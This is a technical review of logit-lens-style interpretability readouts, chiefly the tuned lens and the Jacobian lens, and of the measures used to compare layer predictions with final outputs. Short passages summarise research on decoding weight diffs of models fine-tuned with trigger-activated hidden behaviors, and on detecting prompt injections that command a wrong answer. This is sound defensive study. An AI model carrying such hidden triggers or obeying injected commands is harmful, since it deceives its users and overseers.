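*Jump to Conclusions* (Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar method at about the same time. Its linear shortcut uses a matrix, fitted by least squares, to predict a later layer's state from an earlier one, then decodes the predicted state with the network's own output step. The matrix is fitted to match the final state itself, whereas the tuned lens is trained to match only the final distribution over tokens. Least squares therefore penalizes errors in every high-variance dimension, including outliers that hardly affect the prediction, while the tuned lens isn't penalized for errors that the unembedding removes. Belrose and colleagues left a comparison of the two methods for future work.

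Both methods learn from correlations. A different linear approximation uses the derivative, which measures how much the final state would change if the intermediate state changed slightly. Suppose one entry of a state is 1 when the text is about basketball and 0 otherwise, and a later layer adds 5 to the logit of "Chicago" whenever that entry exceeds 0.5. A regression of the logit on that entry gives a slope of 5, but the derivative is zero at both 0 and 1 because a tiny change from either value doesn't cross the threshold.

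*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, gives this as the main reason to prefer derivatives for inspecting a state. Regression captures associations that later layers have yet to compute, whereas a tiny change to the state doesn't cause those layers to compute anything new. But the derivative also misses real effects, such as the threshold in the example.

The gap between the two approaches depends on how the states are distributed. If they followed a multivariate normal distribution and nothing else affected the final state, the regression matrix would equal the average derivative, by Stein's lemma. Ostrow and colleagues reject an analysis that relies on this lemma because real transformer states have extreme outliers. The final state at a position also depends on other positions through attention. Their contents are correlated with the state being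 decoded, so the regression matrix includes some of their influence as well as the state's own.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), working at Anthropic, turned the derivative approach into a readout in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the table of all the derivatives of one vector's entries with respect to another's, which is called a Jacobian. With t for the position of the state and t′ for the same or a later position, the matrix for layer l is

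J(l) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t),

where the average runs over t, t′ and a set of prompts. The readout is then

layer-wise prediction = softmax(W · LN(J(l) · h(l))).

Within a single position, the Jacobian of a residual network is a product of one factor per remaining layer. Each factor is the identity matrix plus the derivative of that layer's update. If the updates barely respond to small changes in the state, the product is close to the identity matrix, so the J-lens reduces to the logit lens. If a later layer rotates the state back into the output's coordinates, the product includes that rotation, so the J-lens applies it.

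The J-lens does not correct for constant shifts that later layers add to the logits. If later layers subtract 5 from the logit of "table" on every input, the derivative of that subtraction is zero, so the J-lens leaves "table" 5 too high, just as the logit lens does. The J-lens also has no equivalent of the tuned lens's b(l), so it can't output the average final prediction when a state is uninformative.

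Gurnee and colleagues fitted the matrices on one thousand sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text resembling pretraining data. For each sequence, fitting takes one backward pass through the network per entry of the state. For their main model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, they took derivatives of the state just before the last layer, because including that layer sometimes added noise to the readouts.

Averaging over prompts is meant to separate what a state generally disposes the model to say from how the model uses that state in one particular sentence. Averaging over later positions also includes words the model might say at any point from that position on. In the review's example, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model probably retrieves "basketball" when it reads "Jordan", although "basketball" is an unlikely next word there. A derivative that reaches the later "of" can detect that retrieval.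 A 128-token sequence has 8,256 pairings of a position with itself or a later one, and only 128 of these, or 1.6 percent, pair a position with itself.

Counting pairs overstates how much distant positions contribute to the lens, because the derivatives vary in size. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that most of their magnitude lies at short distances and at a few particular positions. It proposes fitting the lens only on the pairs with the largest derivatives and treats the rest as noise. Still, according to the review, versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position recovered unspoken concepts only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured gain came from later positions.

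Ostrow and colleagues worked out which directions the averaging preserves. The strength of the J-lens along a direction is the product of three factors: the size of the effect that a push in that direction has on the final states, the consistency of that effect across later positions, and its consistency across contexts. If a push raises the "stove" logit by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average derivative is zero, even though the direction matters in every context. A document's topic tends to have a steady effect across positions, while the type of word that comes next changes from token to token. The averaging therefore favors the topic and suppresses much of the detail that determines the next token.

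They also warn that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians it averages, and found such a mismatch in four open models. The states that a network produces occupy a curved region of the space, and a small push can either stay within that region or leave it. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) found that much of the J-lens's explanatory power came from pushes that leave the region, contrary to the expectation that pushes within it would account for most of what the lens finds. The lens may therefore depend partly on how the network responds to changes that ordinary text rarely causes.

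The J-lens's divergence from the final prediction is an imperfect measure of convergence because it can be high even when the network has nothing left to do at that position. For example, a state may already contain the finished next-token prediction together with a plan for the end of the sentence, and the J-lens may rank the planned words first.

### Three lenses on the same network

Gurnee and colleagues ran all three lenses on Sonnet 4.5, numbering its layers from 0 to 100 as percentages of depth. The tuned lens was closest to the model's final prediction at every depth, as expected from its training. The J-lens was furthest from it through most of the network, with a higher KL divergence than even the uncorrected logit lens. A researcher could therefore support a claim of early convergence by reporting the tuned lens's curve, or late convergence by reporting the J-lens's, using the same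 model and text.

Gurnee and colleagues base their case for the J-lens on prompts where the model has to work out a concept that appears in neither the question nor the answer. On one such prompt, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then the answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. They conclude that the tuned lens skips ahead to the answer by using early signs of what kind of word it will be to predict the most likely word of that kind.

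They repeated the comparison on six sets of prompts, counting how often each lens ranked the known concept near the top at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six, though only modestly better than the logit lens on two, and the tuned lens came last. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on the two sets where the next token was a period or a line break. It is designed to report the next token, so it had little chance of recovering the concept there, and those two results are due more to its design than to poor fitting.

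The J-lens also did better in interventions. Each lens assigns every word a direction in the state, and Gurnee and colleagues removed the state's component along the direction for the intermediate concept. On the multi-step questions, removing the J-lens's direction changed the output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing either of the other lenses' directions. Swapping one concept's direction for another's also changed the model's answer to match the new concept more often with the J-lens, in models of three sizes.

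This is good evidence that "Mars" was present and in use at those layers, but weaker evidence that "red" was absent, because a state can hold an intermediate concept and a tentative answer at once. "Mars" also appeared lower in the tuned lens's list at some layers. It is unclear whether the translator predicted "red" itself or decoded a tentative answer that the network had already computed. A test would have to alter the network's own early evidence for "red" while leaving intact the other information the translator uses.

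The evidence is clearer in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, where the three lenses almost never agreed on the top token. Yet the directions that the tuned lens and the logit lens assigned to the same word were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities around 0.9. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the tuned lens's constant term, the divergence between the two lenses' predictions fell almost to zero. The matrix A(l) therefore had almost no effect, and the tuned lens's whole advantage came from adding the same vector to every state.

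Gurnee and colleagues say that the tuned lens was ignoring the input at these depths. More precisely, they found that its correction ignored the input, since the formula still includes the state alongside the constant. But a trained readout would behave this way if it had moved toward the average final prediction. The early part of such a curve may then reflect how well a constant guess performs, and its level is weak evidence of how close the network is to an answer.

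Between layers 38 and 58, the J-lens began to detect intermediate concepts, while the logit lens mostly did not. From layer 62 to 92, the logit lens detected more of them and its predictions became more like the J-lens's, while the tuned lens continued to predict the eventual output. In the last few layers, all three gave the same next token. The J-lens's top predictions rarely matched the model's own next token in the early layers and matched it slightly more often in the middle ones. The match rate then rose steeply near the end.

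A late jump of this kind could come from the lens. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for the early boundary, since a J-lens that fails in the first third of a network gives the same result as a network with nothing there to read. To look for the boundary without a lens, they blended the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions and tracked the resulting state at each layer. In early layers, the state moved smoothly between the two countries as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The network does change near that depth, but the experiment doesn't rule out that a better readout could decode something from earlier states.

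### Replications, and a failure on GPT-2

The review reports a partly successful replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, with a J-lens fitted on only 25 prompts. The lens recovered intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts and in prompts with typing errors. The reviewer counted a word-association test as a success despite poor scores, because related words ranked much higher than others. On multi-step factual questions, swapping the final answers had a stronger effect than swapping the intermediate concepts, which the reviewer attributes to the questions being too easy. The replication failed altogether on poetry and arithmetic, possibly because of experimental error or because the model is weaker than Claude. The small number of prompts probably doesn't explain the failures, because Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to outperform both other lenses on Sonnet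 4.5.

The J-lens did much worse in an independent test on GPT-2. The test used 60 held-out prompts and measured where each lens ranked the token that the model went on to predict. On GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 intermediate layers. Its median rank was in the thousands at early layers, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. On GPT-2 medium, the J-lens did better than the logit lens at only one of 23 layers, by one place at around rank 220. Fitting the GPT-2 small J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference.

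Skipping the first positions of each sequence during fitting did help. Those positions often have abnormally large states, and the reference code for the J-lens skips the first 16, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes. On GPT-2 small, skipping 32 positions improved the average rank at early layers from 8,320 to 408, still far behind the logit lens.

One variant of the test only appeared to reverse the result. When the tester kept only the largest 1 percent of the entries in each J-lens matrix, the J-lens won at 7 of the 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top token was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas. The remaining entries belonged to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions. Commas are common, so a readout that always predicts them gets a respectable rank without using the state. The average final prediction has the same advantage.

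Ordinary readouts also benefit from this. The final normalization adds a constant to its output, and the unembedding turns that constant into a bonus for each token that is the same whatever the input. On GPT-2 small, the bonus correlated at about 0.66 with the logarithm of a token's frequency. Without it, the logit lens's median rank at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910, and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992, close to the bottom of the vocabulary. The J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at every layer, but a good part of what had looked like early prediction by either lens was a bias toward common tokens.

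The failure counts against the J-lens more on some measures than on others. Gurnee and colleagues' own J-lens also did worst at recovering the next token, so that part of the GPT-2 result agrees with theirs. On tokens up to five positions ahead, where the J-lens should have had an advantage, it trailed by 8 to 9 nats at every distance on GPT-2 small and by 5 to 7 on GPT-2 medium. This conflicts with the idea that the lens reads out what a model will say later. However, the result comes from two small models, with at most 355 million parameters, on which the logit lens works unusually well. The test also included no prompts with a known intermediate concept, on which the J-lens had done best.

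*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compared Qwen3.5-4B, a model of intermediate size, with versions containing a hidden behavior activated by a trigger, and decoded the differences in their weights into words. Words naming the hidden behavior had a better median rank across layers with the J-lens than with the logit lens in 10 of 12 settings. Combining the layers rarely helped, because the J-lens raised the same unrelated tokens in many of them.

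The study had more success with a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey called the J++-lens, which beat the logit lens in all 12 settings. It sorts the states at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each, and combines the averages in a sum with trained weights. Clusters with incoherent readouts get small or negative weights. Training uses questions whose answers depend on an unstated intermediate step, such as how many chambers there are in the organ that pumps blood, and rewards the lens for naming the organ. Unlike the original J-lens, then, the J++-lens is trained, but it learns to show the intermediate step rather than to match the final prediction, as the tuned lens does.

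Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, offers ready-made J-lenses for 36 models, the largest of which is a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. A convergence curve plotted with one of these lenses will probably stay high until late in the network.

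## Measures of the gap between two predictions

A researcher must choose how to compare a layer's prediction with the final one, whichever lens produces it. Suppose the network's final prediction gives "stove", "table" and "floor" probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. Layer A gives them 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, and layer B gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Layer A's probabilities are close to the final ones, but its top token is "table" instead of "stove". Layer B matches the final top token but nearly rules out "table".

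| Measure | Layer A | Layer B | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, final to layer | 0.005 nats | 1.46 nats | 0 to infinity |
| KL divergence, layer to final | 0.005 nats | 0.61 nats | 0 to infinity |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.001 nats | 0.18 nats | 0 to 0.69 nats |
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0 to 1 |
| Top-1 agreement | no | yes | yes or no |
| Top-2 overlap | 100% | 50% or 100% (tie) | 0 to 100% |
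| Rank of the final top token | 2 | 1 | 1 to vocabulary size |
| Kendall's tau (rank correlation) | 0.33 | 0.67 | −1 to 1 |
| Entropy (0.86 nats for the final prediction) | 0.86 nats | 0.11 nats | 0 to log of vocabulary size |

The divergences, total variation and entropy all put layer A closer to the final prediction. Top-1 agreement, rank and Kendall's tau favor layer B.

### The two directions of the KL divergence

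The KL divergence from the final prediction to the layer's prediction weights each token's log ratio by its final probability. For layer B, "table" contributes 0.45 · ln(0.45/0.01), or 1.71 nats, which exceeds the total of 1.46 because the term for "stove" is negative. The reverse divergence weights by the layer's probabilities, so "table", at 0.01, contributes little and the total is only 0.61 nats. For layer A, the two divergences are equal because the layer swaps the final probabilities of two tokens and leaves the rest unchanged.

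The final-to-layer divergence penalizes a layer for giving too little probability to tokens that are likely in the final prediction, while the layer-to-final divergence penalizes it for giving too much to tokens that are unlikely there. Suppose a layer gives half its probability to a nonsense token such as "Garland", which has a final probability of one in a hundred million, and gives every other token half its final probability. The final-to-layer divergence is only 0.69 nats, but the layer-to-final divergence is 8.5 nats. A curve of the usual final-to-layer divergence can therefore look fairly good at a layer whose top guess has almost no probability in the final prediction.

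KL divergence can be infinite in either direction when a token's probability is zero. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026), which compares a model's predictions for the same word in different contexts, avoids this by adding a small constant. The choice of constant affects the largest values.

The same study also measures the cosine distance between logit vectors, which depends only on their directions. This distance can be above zero even when the two predictions are identical. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give exactly the same probabilities as logits of 102, 101 and 100, but the cosine distance between them is 0.22.

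### Why the KL divergence is not a distance

Unlike an ordinary distance, the KL divergence can differ between the two directions, and going through an intermediate point can make the total smaller. For example, M, the average of layer B's prediction and the final prediction, has probabilities of 0.74, 0.23 and 0.03. The divergence from the final prediction to B is 1.46 nats, but the divergences from the final prediction to M (0.13 nats) and from M to B (0.55 nats) add up to only 0.68.

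Readers of *interpreting GPT* raised this point about GPT-2's apparent jump away from its input, and nostalgebraist conceded that it was misleading to picture a path from input to output.

The example shows how such a picture can mislead. Let B be the decoded input and M the state after the first layer. By total variation, M is exactly halfway between B and the final prediction. Divergence makes M look 91 percent of the way there, because the divergence from the final prediction drops from 1.46 nats at B to 0.13 at M. But the divergence from B to M is only 0.23 nats, so M is also still close to the input.

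The divergence from GPT-2's decoded input to a later layer, which nostalgebraist plotted afterwards, is roughly the surprisal of the current token under that layer's prediction, because the decoded input puts almost all its probability on that token. It doesn't measure how the layer distributes probability among the other tokens.

### Bounded measures

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each distribution with their average, m:

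JSD(p, q) = ½ · KL(p ‖ m) + ½ · KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½ · (p + q).

Since m is the average of the two distributions, neither can give any token more than twice the probability that m gives it. The JSD therefore can't exceed ln 2, which is about 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. It stays finite even when one distribution gives a token zero probability and the other doesn't. Lin (1991) emphasized this advantage when introducing this family of measures in *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy*. Swapping the two distributions doesn't change the JSD, and its square root is a true distance.

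However, the JSD barely changes while a layer's prediction is still far from the final one. Suppose the final prediction gives "stove" a probability of 1, and a layer raises that word's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand. The KL divergence falls from 13.8 to 6.9 nats, but the JSD only falls from 0.693 to 0.689. A JSD curve can therefore look flat through early layers even when their predictions are steadily getting closer to the final one. This also affects any settling depth based on a JSD threshold.

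Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It is also the largest difference between the two predictions' probabilities for any set of tokens. Because it uses differences rather than ratios, a rare token can contribute very little even when its two probabilities differ by a large factor. If the final prediction gives a token a probability of 0.01, the layer gives it one in a billion, and both give the rest to the same other token, the total variation is 0.01 and the JSD is 0.003 nats. The KL divergence is 0.15 nats, about 29 times its value for layer A, which has the wrong top token.

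Corander, Remes and Koski derive upper and lower bounds on the JSD from the square of the total variation in *On the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the variation distance for categorical probability distributions*. Simpler general bounds put the JSD, in nats, between half the squared total variation and 0.69 times the total variation, so if either measure is close to zero, the other is too. A small KL divergence also guarantees a small total variation, but the KL divergence can be large even when the total variation is small.

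Some studies use the Euclidean length of the difference between the two probability vectors. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) uses it for experiments that skip layers because it gave clearer plots than the KL divergence. The length is 0.07 for layer A and 0.65 for layer B, and its maximum is 1.41. It is even less sensitive to rare tokens than total variation. If a layer moves half the total probability from one token to 10,000 tokens that previously had almost none, in equal shares, the length calculated over those 10,000 tokens alone is only about 0.005.

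### Top tokens and rankings

Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs on which the layer's top token matches the final output's top token. It ignores the rest of the distribution, so rare tokens have no effect unless one of them ranks first. It can change abruptly when two tokens are nearly tied. In layer A, for example, shifting just over 0.025 in probability from "table" to "stove" would restore agreement.

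Top-k overlap is the share of the layer's k most probable tokens that are also among the final prediction's k most probable. It is less sensitive to a near tie for first place, but it ignores the order within the k and can be just as sensitive to a tie at the cutoff. In layer B, "table" and "floor" tie for second place, so the top-2 overlap depends on how the software breaks ties. When the final prediction gives one token nearly all the probability, most of a top-5 overlap depends on tokens the network would almost never output.

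Csordás and colleagues used the logit lens to measure KL divergence and top-5 overlap in Llama 3.1 70B on math problems. Around the middle of the network, the divergence began to drop and the overlap began to rise sharply. They take this as evidence that the second half of the network refines the current prediction. A change in confidence alone would not have altered the overlap, so it was probably not the only cause of the drop in divergence.

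The rank of the final output's top token in an intermediate layer shows progress that top-1 agreement misses, but it ignores how far apart the probabilities are. "Stove" ranks second in layer A with a probability of 0.45, and it would still rank second if its probability were 0.01 and the top token's were 0.98.

Kendall's tau compares whole rankings. It is the number of token pairs that both predictions put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Layer A has two pairs in the same order as the final output and one reversed, which gives 0.33. Every pair counts equally, so in a large vocabulary the result depends almost entirely on tokens that the model will almost never produce. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 1.26 billion pairs, of which only 45 are among the top ten tokens.

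The measure makes more sense in chess, where a position often has only a few dozen legal moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) decoded each layer of a 15-layer network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero into probabilities for the legal moves. On 10,000 positions, the typical correlation with the final ranking was negative in early layers, stayed low until around layer 12, and then rose sharply. Restricting the comparison to moves that ranked in the top five at any layer gave nearly the same result, so the low correlation was not just due to noise in the ranking of bad moves.

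They also tracked entropy, the average surprise of a prediction under its own probabilities. High entropy means the probability is spread over many options. The median entropy changed only slightly with depth, from which Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the layers reorder the moves rather than gradually sharpen an existing preference. Entropy alone could not have shown this reordering, because it ignores which option has which probability. Layer A has the same entropy as the final prediction, and would keep it if "floor" had the 0.50 and "stove" the 0.05. The median could also stay nearly constant while predictions for some positions become sharper and others become less certain.

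Rare tokens affect entropy mainly in large numbers, because thousands of small probabilities can add up. According to *PatchLens*, logit-lens heatmaps usually show each layer's top token along with the token's probability or rank, or the layer's entropy. The entropy and the top token's probability describe only that layer, so neither measures convergence unless it is compared with the final output.

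### When only confidence changes

Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number changes the probabilities but not their order. In the example, the final prediction corresponds to logits of 2.30, 2.20 and 0. Suppose three successive layers have logits 0.1, 0.5 and 1 times as large. Their KL divergences from the final prediction fall steadily, from 0.18 to 0.04 to 0 nats, although all three layers rank the tokens identically. As the factor grows past 1, the divergence rises again, without limit.

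Researchers can estimate how much of a divergence comes from confidence by multiplying the layer's logits by the factor that makes the divergence smallest. For layer B, a factor of about 0.15 gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 and cuts the divergence from 1.46 to 0.18 nats, so most of the gap came from overconfidence. No factor noticeably reduces layer A's small divergence, which comes from the order of the top two tokens.

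Networks adjust their confidence in roughly this way. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons" in the last layer. These neurons write large values to directions that the unembedding almost ignores. The values hardly affect the logits directly, but they lengthen the state, so the final normalization divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink.

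Stolfo and colleagues tested how much of a neuron's effect on GPT-2 small's loss passes through the normalization. They fixed the neuron's activity at its average and measured the change in loss, once with the normalization's divisor free to change and once with it held constant. Holding the divisor constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made the effect much smaller for six entropy neurons. They found entropy neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They also found neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, which moves the output toward or away from the overall frequency distribution of tokens.

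*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) disabled the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 medium. The entropy fell by more than 3 percent, while the loss changed by only 0.1 percent. In a version of the model without layer normalization, neither changed. This is good evidence that entropy neurons act through layer normalization, but the effect is small, so they may explain only a little of the fall in a typical convergence curve.

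### Protein models: a stable top choice and a falling divergence

Protein language models are trained on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of text. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) measured convergence in 26 of these models from seven families. Some of the models predict the next amino acid, and others fill in hidden ones. For the second kind, the researchers hid 15 percent of each sequence and decoded only the hidden positions.

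The study trained a tuned lens for each model on about 435,000 proteins and evaluated it on 40 others. It reports the KL divergence from the final prediction to each layer's prediction. It also reports top-1 agreement, because probabilities can shift a lot without changing the top choice. It doesn't compare longer lists because there are only about 20 amino acids, so two random top-5 lists would overlap by 25 percent on average.

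Across the families, top-1 agreement was often fairly high in early layers and stayed stable through much of the network. The divergence changed little at first and then fell more clearly toward the end. Siji and colleagues conclude that the top choice is often fixed well before the last layer, and that later layers mainly refine the confidence. Either measure alone would have been misleading, because the divergence would suggest that the prediction was still forming late in the network, and the agreement that little happened there.

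One of three reasons for caution is that the pattern isn't uniform. In ESM2, the model family the study uses as its main example, the study describes agreement as lower in early layers and rising toward the end, with the largest gains in the final layers of the bigger models. The late layers of those models evidently changed many top choices.

Early agreement can be easy to achieve when there are only 20 options. If the final top choice is the same common amino acid at 20 percent of positions, a readout that always predicts that amino acid will agree 20 percent of the time without using the layer's state. Even when average agreement is stable across layers, the positions that agree may differ from one layer to the next.

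Third, a tuned lens partly forecasts the model's final prediction, so an early layer may look unconfident because the final prediction can't yet be determined from it. Later layers then appear to refine confidence when they are actually supplying information about the input.

The study also tests layers on ProteinGym, a collection of 217 sets of laboratory experiments that measure how mutations affect proteins. For models that fill in hidden amino acids, a layer's score for a mutation is the log probability of the new amino acid minus that of the original, which equals the difference between their logits. The test computes the rank correlation between these scores and the measured effects. Multiplying all of a layer's logits by the same positive factor leaves the ranking unchanged, so changes in confidence can't easily distort the result.

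In ESM2 models with at least 650 million parameters, the correlation was strong by the middle layers and rose little toward the end, which supports the idea that late layers mostly refine the prediction. But in ESM3, which also takes protein structure as input, performance was nearly flat for the first 60 percent of the layers and improved mostly after that. These scores come from the models' own output step rather than the tuned lens, so their depths don't line up exactly with the other curves. They also measure how well each layer predicts experimental results, which may not peak at the layer whose prediction is closest to the final one.

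### Choosing and reporting a measure

The right measure depends on how the prediction will be used. If a system always outputs the most probable token, top-1 agreement gives the share of outputs that would stay the same if it stopped early. If the system samples, total variation is more relevant. With the best possible pairing of random draws, samples from layer A would match samples from the final prediction 95 percent of the time, and samples from layer B 52 percent. The final-to-layer KL divergence helps find likely tokens to which a layer gives too little probability, and the reverse direction helps find implausible tokens to which it gives too much. The JSD is useful for averages when a few extreme inputs should not dominate. Rank is useful for following one answer through the layers, and Kendall's tau for comparing small sets of options, such as chess moves. Entropy helps explain changes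 in the other measures.

Relying on the KL divergence alone is especially risky when comparing models. *Lngram* (2026), which adds a memory module to a language model, found that the divergence was lower than in a comparison model at most layers after the first, and concluded that information relevant to the prediction emerged earlier. *Persistent Visual Memory* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar conclusion about a module that gives a vision-language model repeated access to an image. In its plot, the difference between the models appears after layer 8, where the first module is located, and then grows.

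Each model's curve measures the gap from its own final prediction, so a model can have a lower curve just because its final prediction is less confident. A layer that gives all 50,257 GPT-2 tokens the same probability has a divergence of 9.8 nats from a final prediction with an entropy of 1 nat, but only 7.8 nats if the entropy is 3. The model with the higher entropy would start with a lower curve before its layers had contributed anything. The formula in *Persistent Visual Memory* also omits the final normalization, so a module that only changed the magnitude of the hidden states could shift the curve. Top-1 agreement at each layer and the entropy of each model's final prediction would help to distinguish earlier convergence from a difference in confidence.

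Even for a single model, the value of the KL divergence depends on its direction and unit. For layer B, it is 1.46 nats (2.10 bits) in one direction and 0.61 nats (0.87 bits) in the other. Belrose and colleagues specify both the direction and the unit for their measure of bias, while Huang and colleagues give the direction but not the base of the logarithm, which sets the unit.

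## The layer at which a prediction settles

Many studies reduce each convergence curve to one number, the layer at which the prediction settles. This number is easy to average, compare between tasks and correlate with accuracy. The chosen layer depends on how close its prediction must be to the final one, and on whether later layers must stay that close.

### First crossing and lasting settlement

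Suppose a five-layer network has divergences of 0.9, 0.4, 0.8, 0.3 and 0 after its successive layers, and a researcher accepts anything up to 0.5 as settled. The curve first meets the threshold at layer 2, but it rises again at layer 3 and stays below only from layer 4. With D(l) for the divergence after layer l and g for the threshold, the two settling depths are

first crossing = smallest l with D(l) ≤ g

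lasting settlement = smallest l with D(j) ≤ g for every j ≥ l.

The first crossing is the earliest layer at which stopping would have given nearly the same output as running the whole network. The lasting settlement is the layer from which the decoded prediction stays close to the final output. The first crossing never comes later than the lasting settlement, and they are the same layer if the curve crosses the threshold only once.

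In real networks, the divergence from the final prediction can fall and then rise again, sometimes because the intermediate prediction passes through the final one and becomes more confident before returning to it. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* applied the logit lens to short family stories that end just before a word such as "daughter". In almost all the models tested, the total probability of family words dipped in the last layers, and the entropy of the decoded prediction fell and then rose again. Suppose the final prediction gives "daughter" 0.6 and "niece" 0.4, and four successive layers give "daughter" 0.3, 0.6, 0.95 and 0.6. The KL divergences are 0.19, 0, 0.56 and 0 nats. With a threshold of 0.1 nats, the divergence first falls below the threshold at layer 2 but stays below it only from layer 4.

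*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* applied both definitions to the eventual token's rank under the tuned lens. Determiners such as "the" first reached rank 1 at about layer 5 on average in Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives first did so at nearly layer 20. In three-token answers to factual questions, such as "New York City", the first token reached rank 1 at about layer 27 of Pythia-6.9B, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Measuring the last crossing instead gave similar orderings.

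Neither definition removes the readout's bias toward common words. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the tuned lens's top token was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75 percent of the time, and almost 80 percent of those predictions differed from the final one. If the top token is "the" at the first layer and stays "the" through the last, both definitions count the prediction as settling early, whether or not the first layer held any evidence for it. The study attributes the early arrival of function words to these initial predictions of common tokens.

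The choice of numerical threshold can also shift the settling depth by many layers where the curve is nearly flat. If a divergence falls evenly from 0.55 at layer 10 to 0.45 at layer 30, a threshold of 0.54 puts the settling depth at layer 12 and a threshold of 0.46 puts it at layer 28.

### Prediction depth in image networks

*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) tracks only the predicted class, so it needs no numerical threshold. To get a prediction for an image at a given layer, it finds the 30 training images whose states at that layer are nearest to the image's state and takes their most common label. This works at every layer, even when the state's dimensions change between layers, because it only compares states from the same layer.

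The prediction depth is the number of the first layer after which the neighbors' vote matches the network's final class and stays the same through every later layer. If the vote matches from the input onward, the depth is 0. For an image that the network classifies as a bird, votes of "cat", "bird", "cat", "bird" and "bird" after layers 1 to 5 give a prediction depth of 4. The vote for "bird" after layer 2 doesn't count because the vote changes back to "cat" after layer 3.

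Baldock and colleagues measured prediction depth in two convolutional networks and a plain feed-forward network, on four image datasets. The average depth in ResNet18 was smallest for Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and largest for CIFAR100, which has 100 classes. Depths for individual images were highly consistent across training runs and similar architectures. When the prediction for an image settled in an early layer of one network, separately trained networks were more likely to predict the same class as each other. These results make prediction depth a good candidate for measuring how difficult an image is.

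An image's depth also depends on the training data and the training method. A mislabeled image tends to have a small depth when researchers leave it out of training, because the network readily assigns it to the class it resembles. The same image has a large depth when it is in the training set and the network has to learn the wrong label. When Baldock and colleagues used a loss that doesn't reward confidence, along with a different optimizer, the training images clustered by class only in the last layers. Since they changed the loss and the optimizer together, the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

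### The same test on a language model

Baldock and colleagues also found that networks tended to learn images with small prediction depths earlier in training. Belrose and colleagues repeated this comparison on Pythia 12B, replacing the neighbor vote with the tuned lens and, separately, the logit lens. For each multiple-choice question, they found the layer after which the top answer stopped changing. They also used 143 checkpoints saved during training to find the step after which the model's top answer stayed the same as the fully trained model's. They then computed the rank correlation between that layer and that training step across the questions in each of 11 tasks.

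With the tuned lens, all 11 correlations were positive, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. They averaged 0.49, compared with 0.32 for the logit lens, and the tuned lens gave the higher correlation on eight tasks. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens. A researcher using only the logit lens would have concluded that predictions on QQP settle at earlier layers for examples the model learns later in training.

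The positive correlations are good evidence that prediction depth tracks something about the input. But on tasks where the final model's accuracy is near or below chance, the training step at which an input counts as "learned" is when the model's answer stopped changing, not when it became correct. The final model answered 21 percent of questions correctly on LogiQA, a logic test with four options, where chance is 25 percent. On QNLI, which has two options, it answered 53 percent correctly, where chance is 50 percent.

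Near ties may explain part of the correlation. If the final model gives two answers nearly equal scores, small changes can reverse their order, both from layer to layer and from one training step to the next. In one of their image networks, Baldock and colleagues found a correlation of −0.70 between prediction depth and the gap between the two largest logits. Since this gap can be measured without a lens, a useful test would be to check whether prediction depth still correlates with the training step among inputs with similar gaps.

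### Using the whole trajectory

The depth at which a prediction settles leaves out most of how the prediction changes across layers. Belrose and colleagues tried using the full set of changes to detect prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions. They gave Pythia 12B questions from nine tasks, with and without an added command to print a wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded the log probability of every answer option at every layer. They then trained two standard outlier detectors on the normal prompts only.

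A detector's score is the chance that it ranks an injected prompt as more anomalous than a normal one, where 0.5 is guessing. With tuned-lens trajectories, the better detector scored between 0.99 and 1 on five of the nine tasks. But a baseline that measured only how far a new state at one middle layer lay from the normal ones did as well or better on eight of the nine. The exception was ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, where the trajectories scored 0.81 and the baseline 0.57. The trajectories contain a signal, but detecting most of these attacks did not require decoding any predictions.

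### The deep-thinking ratio

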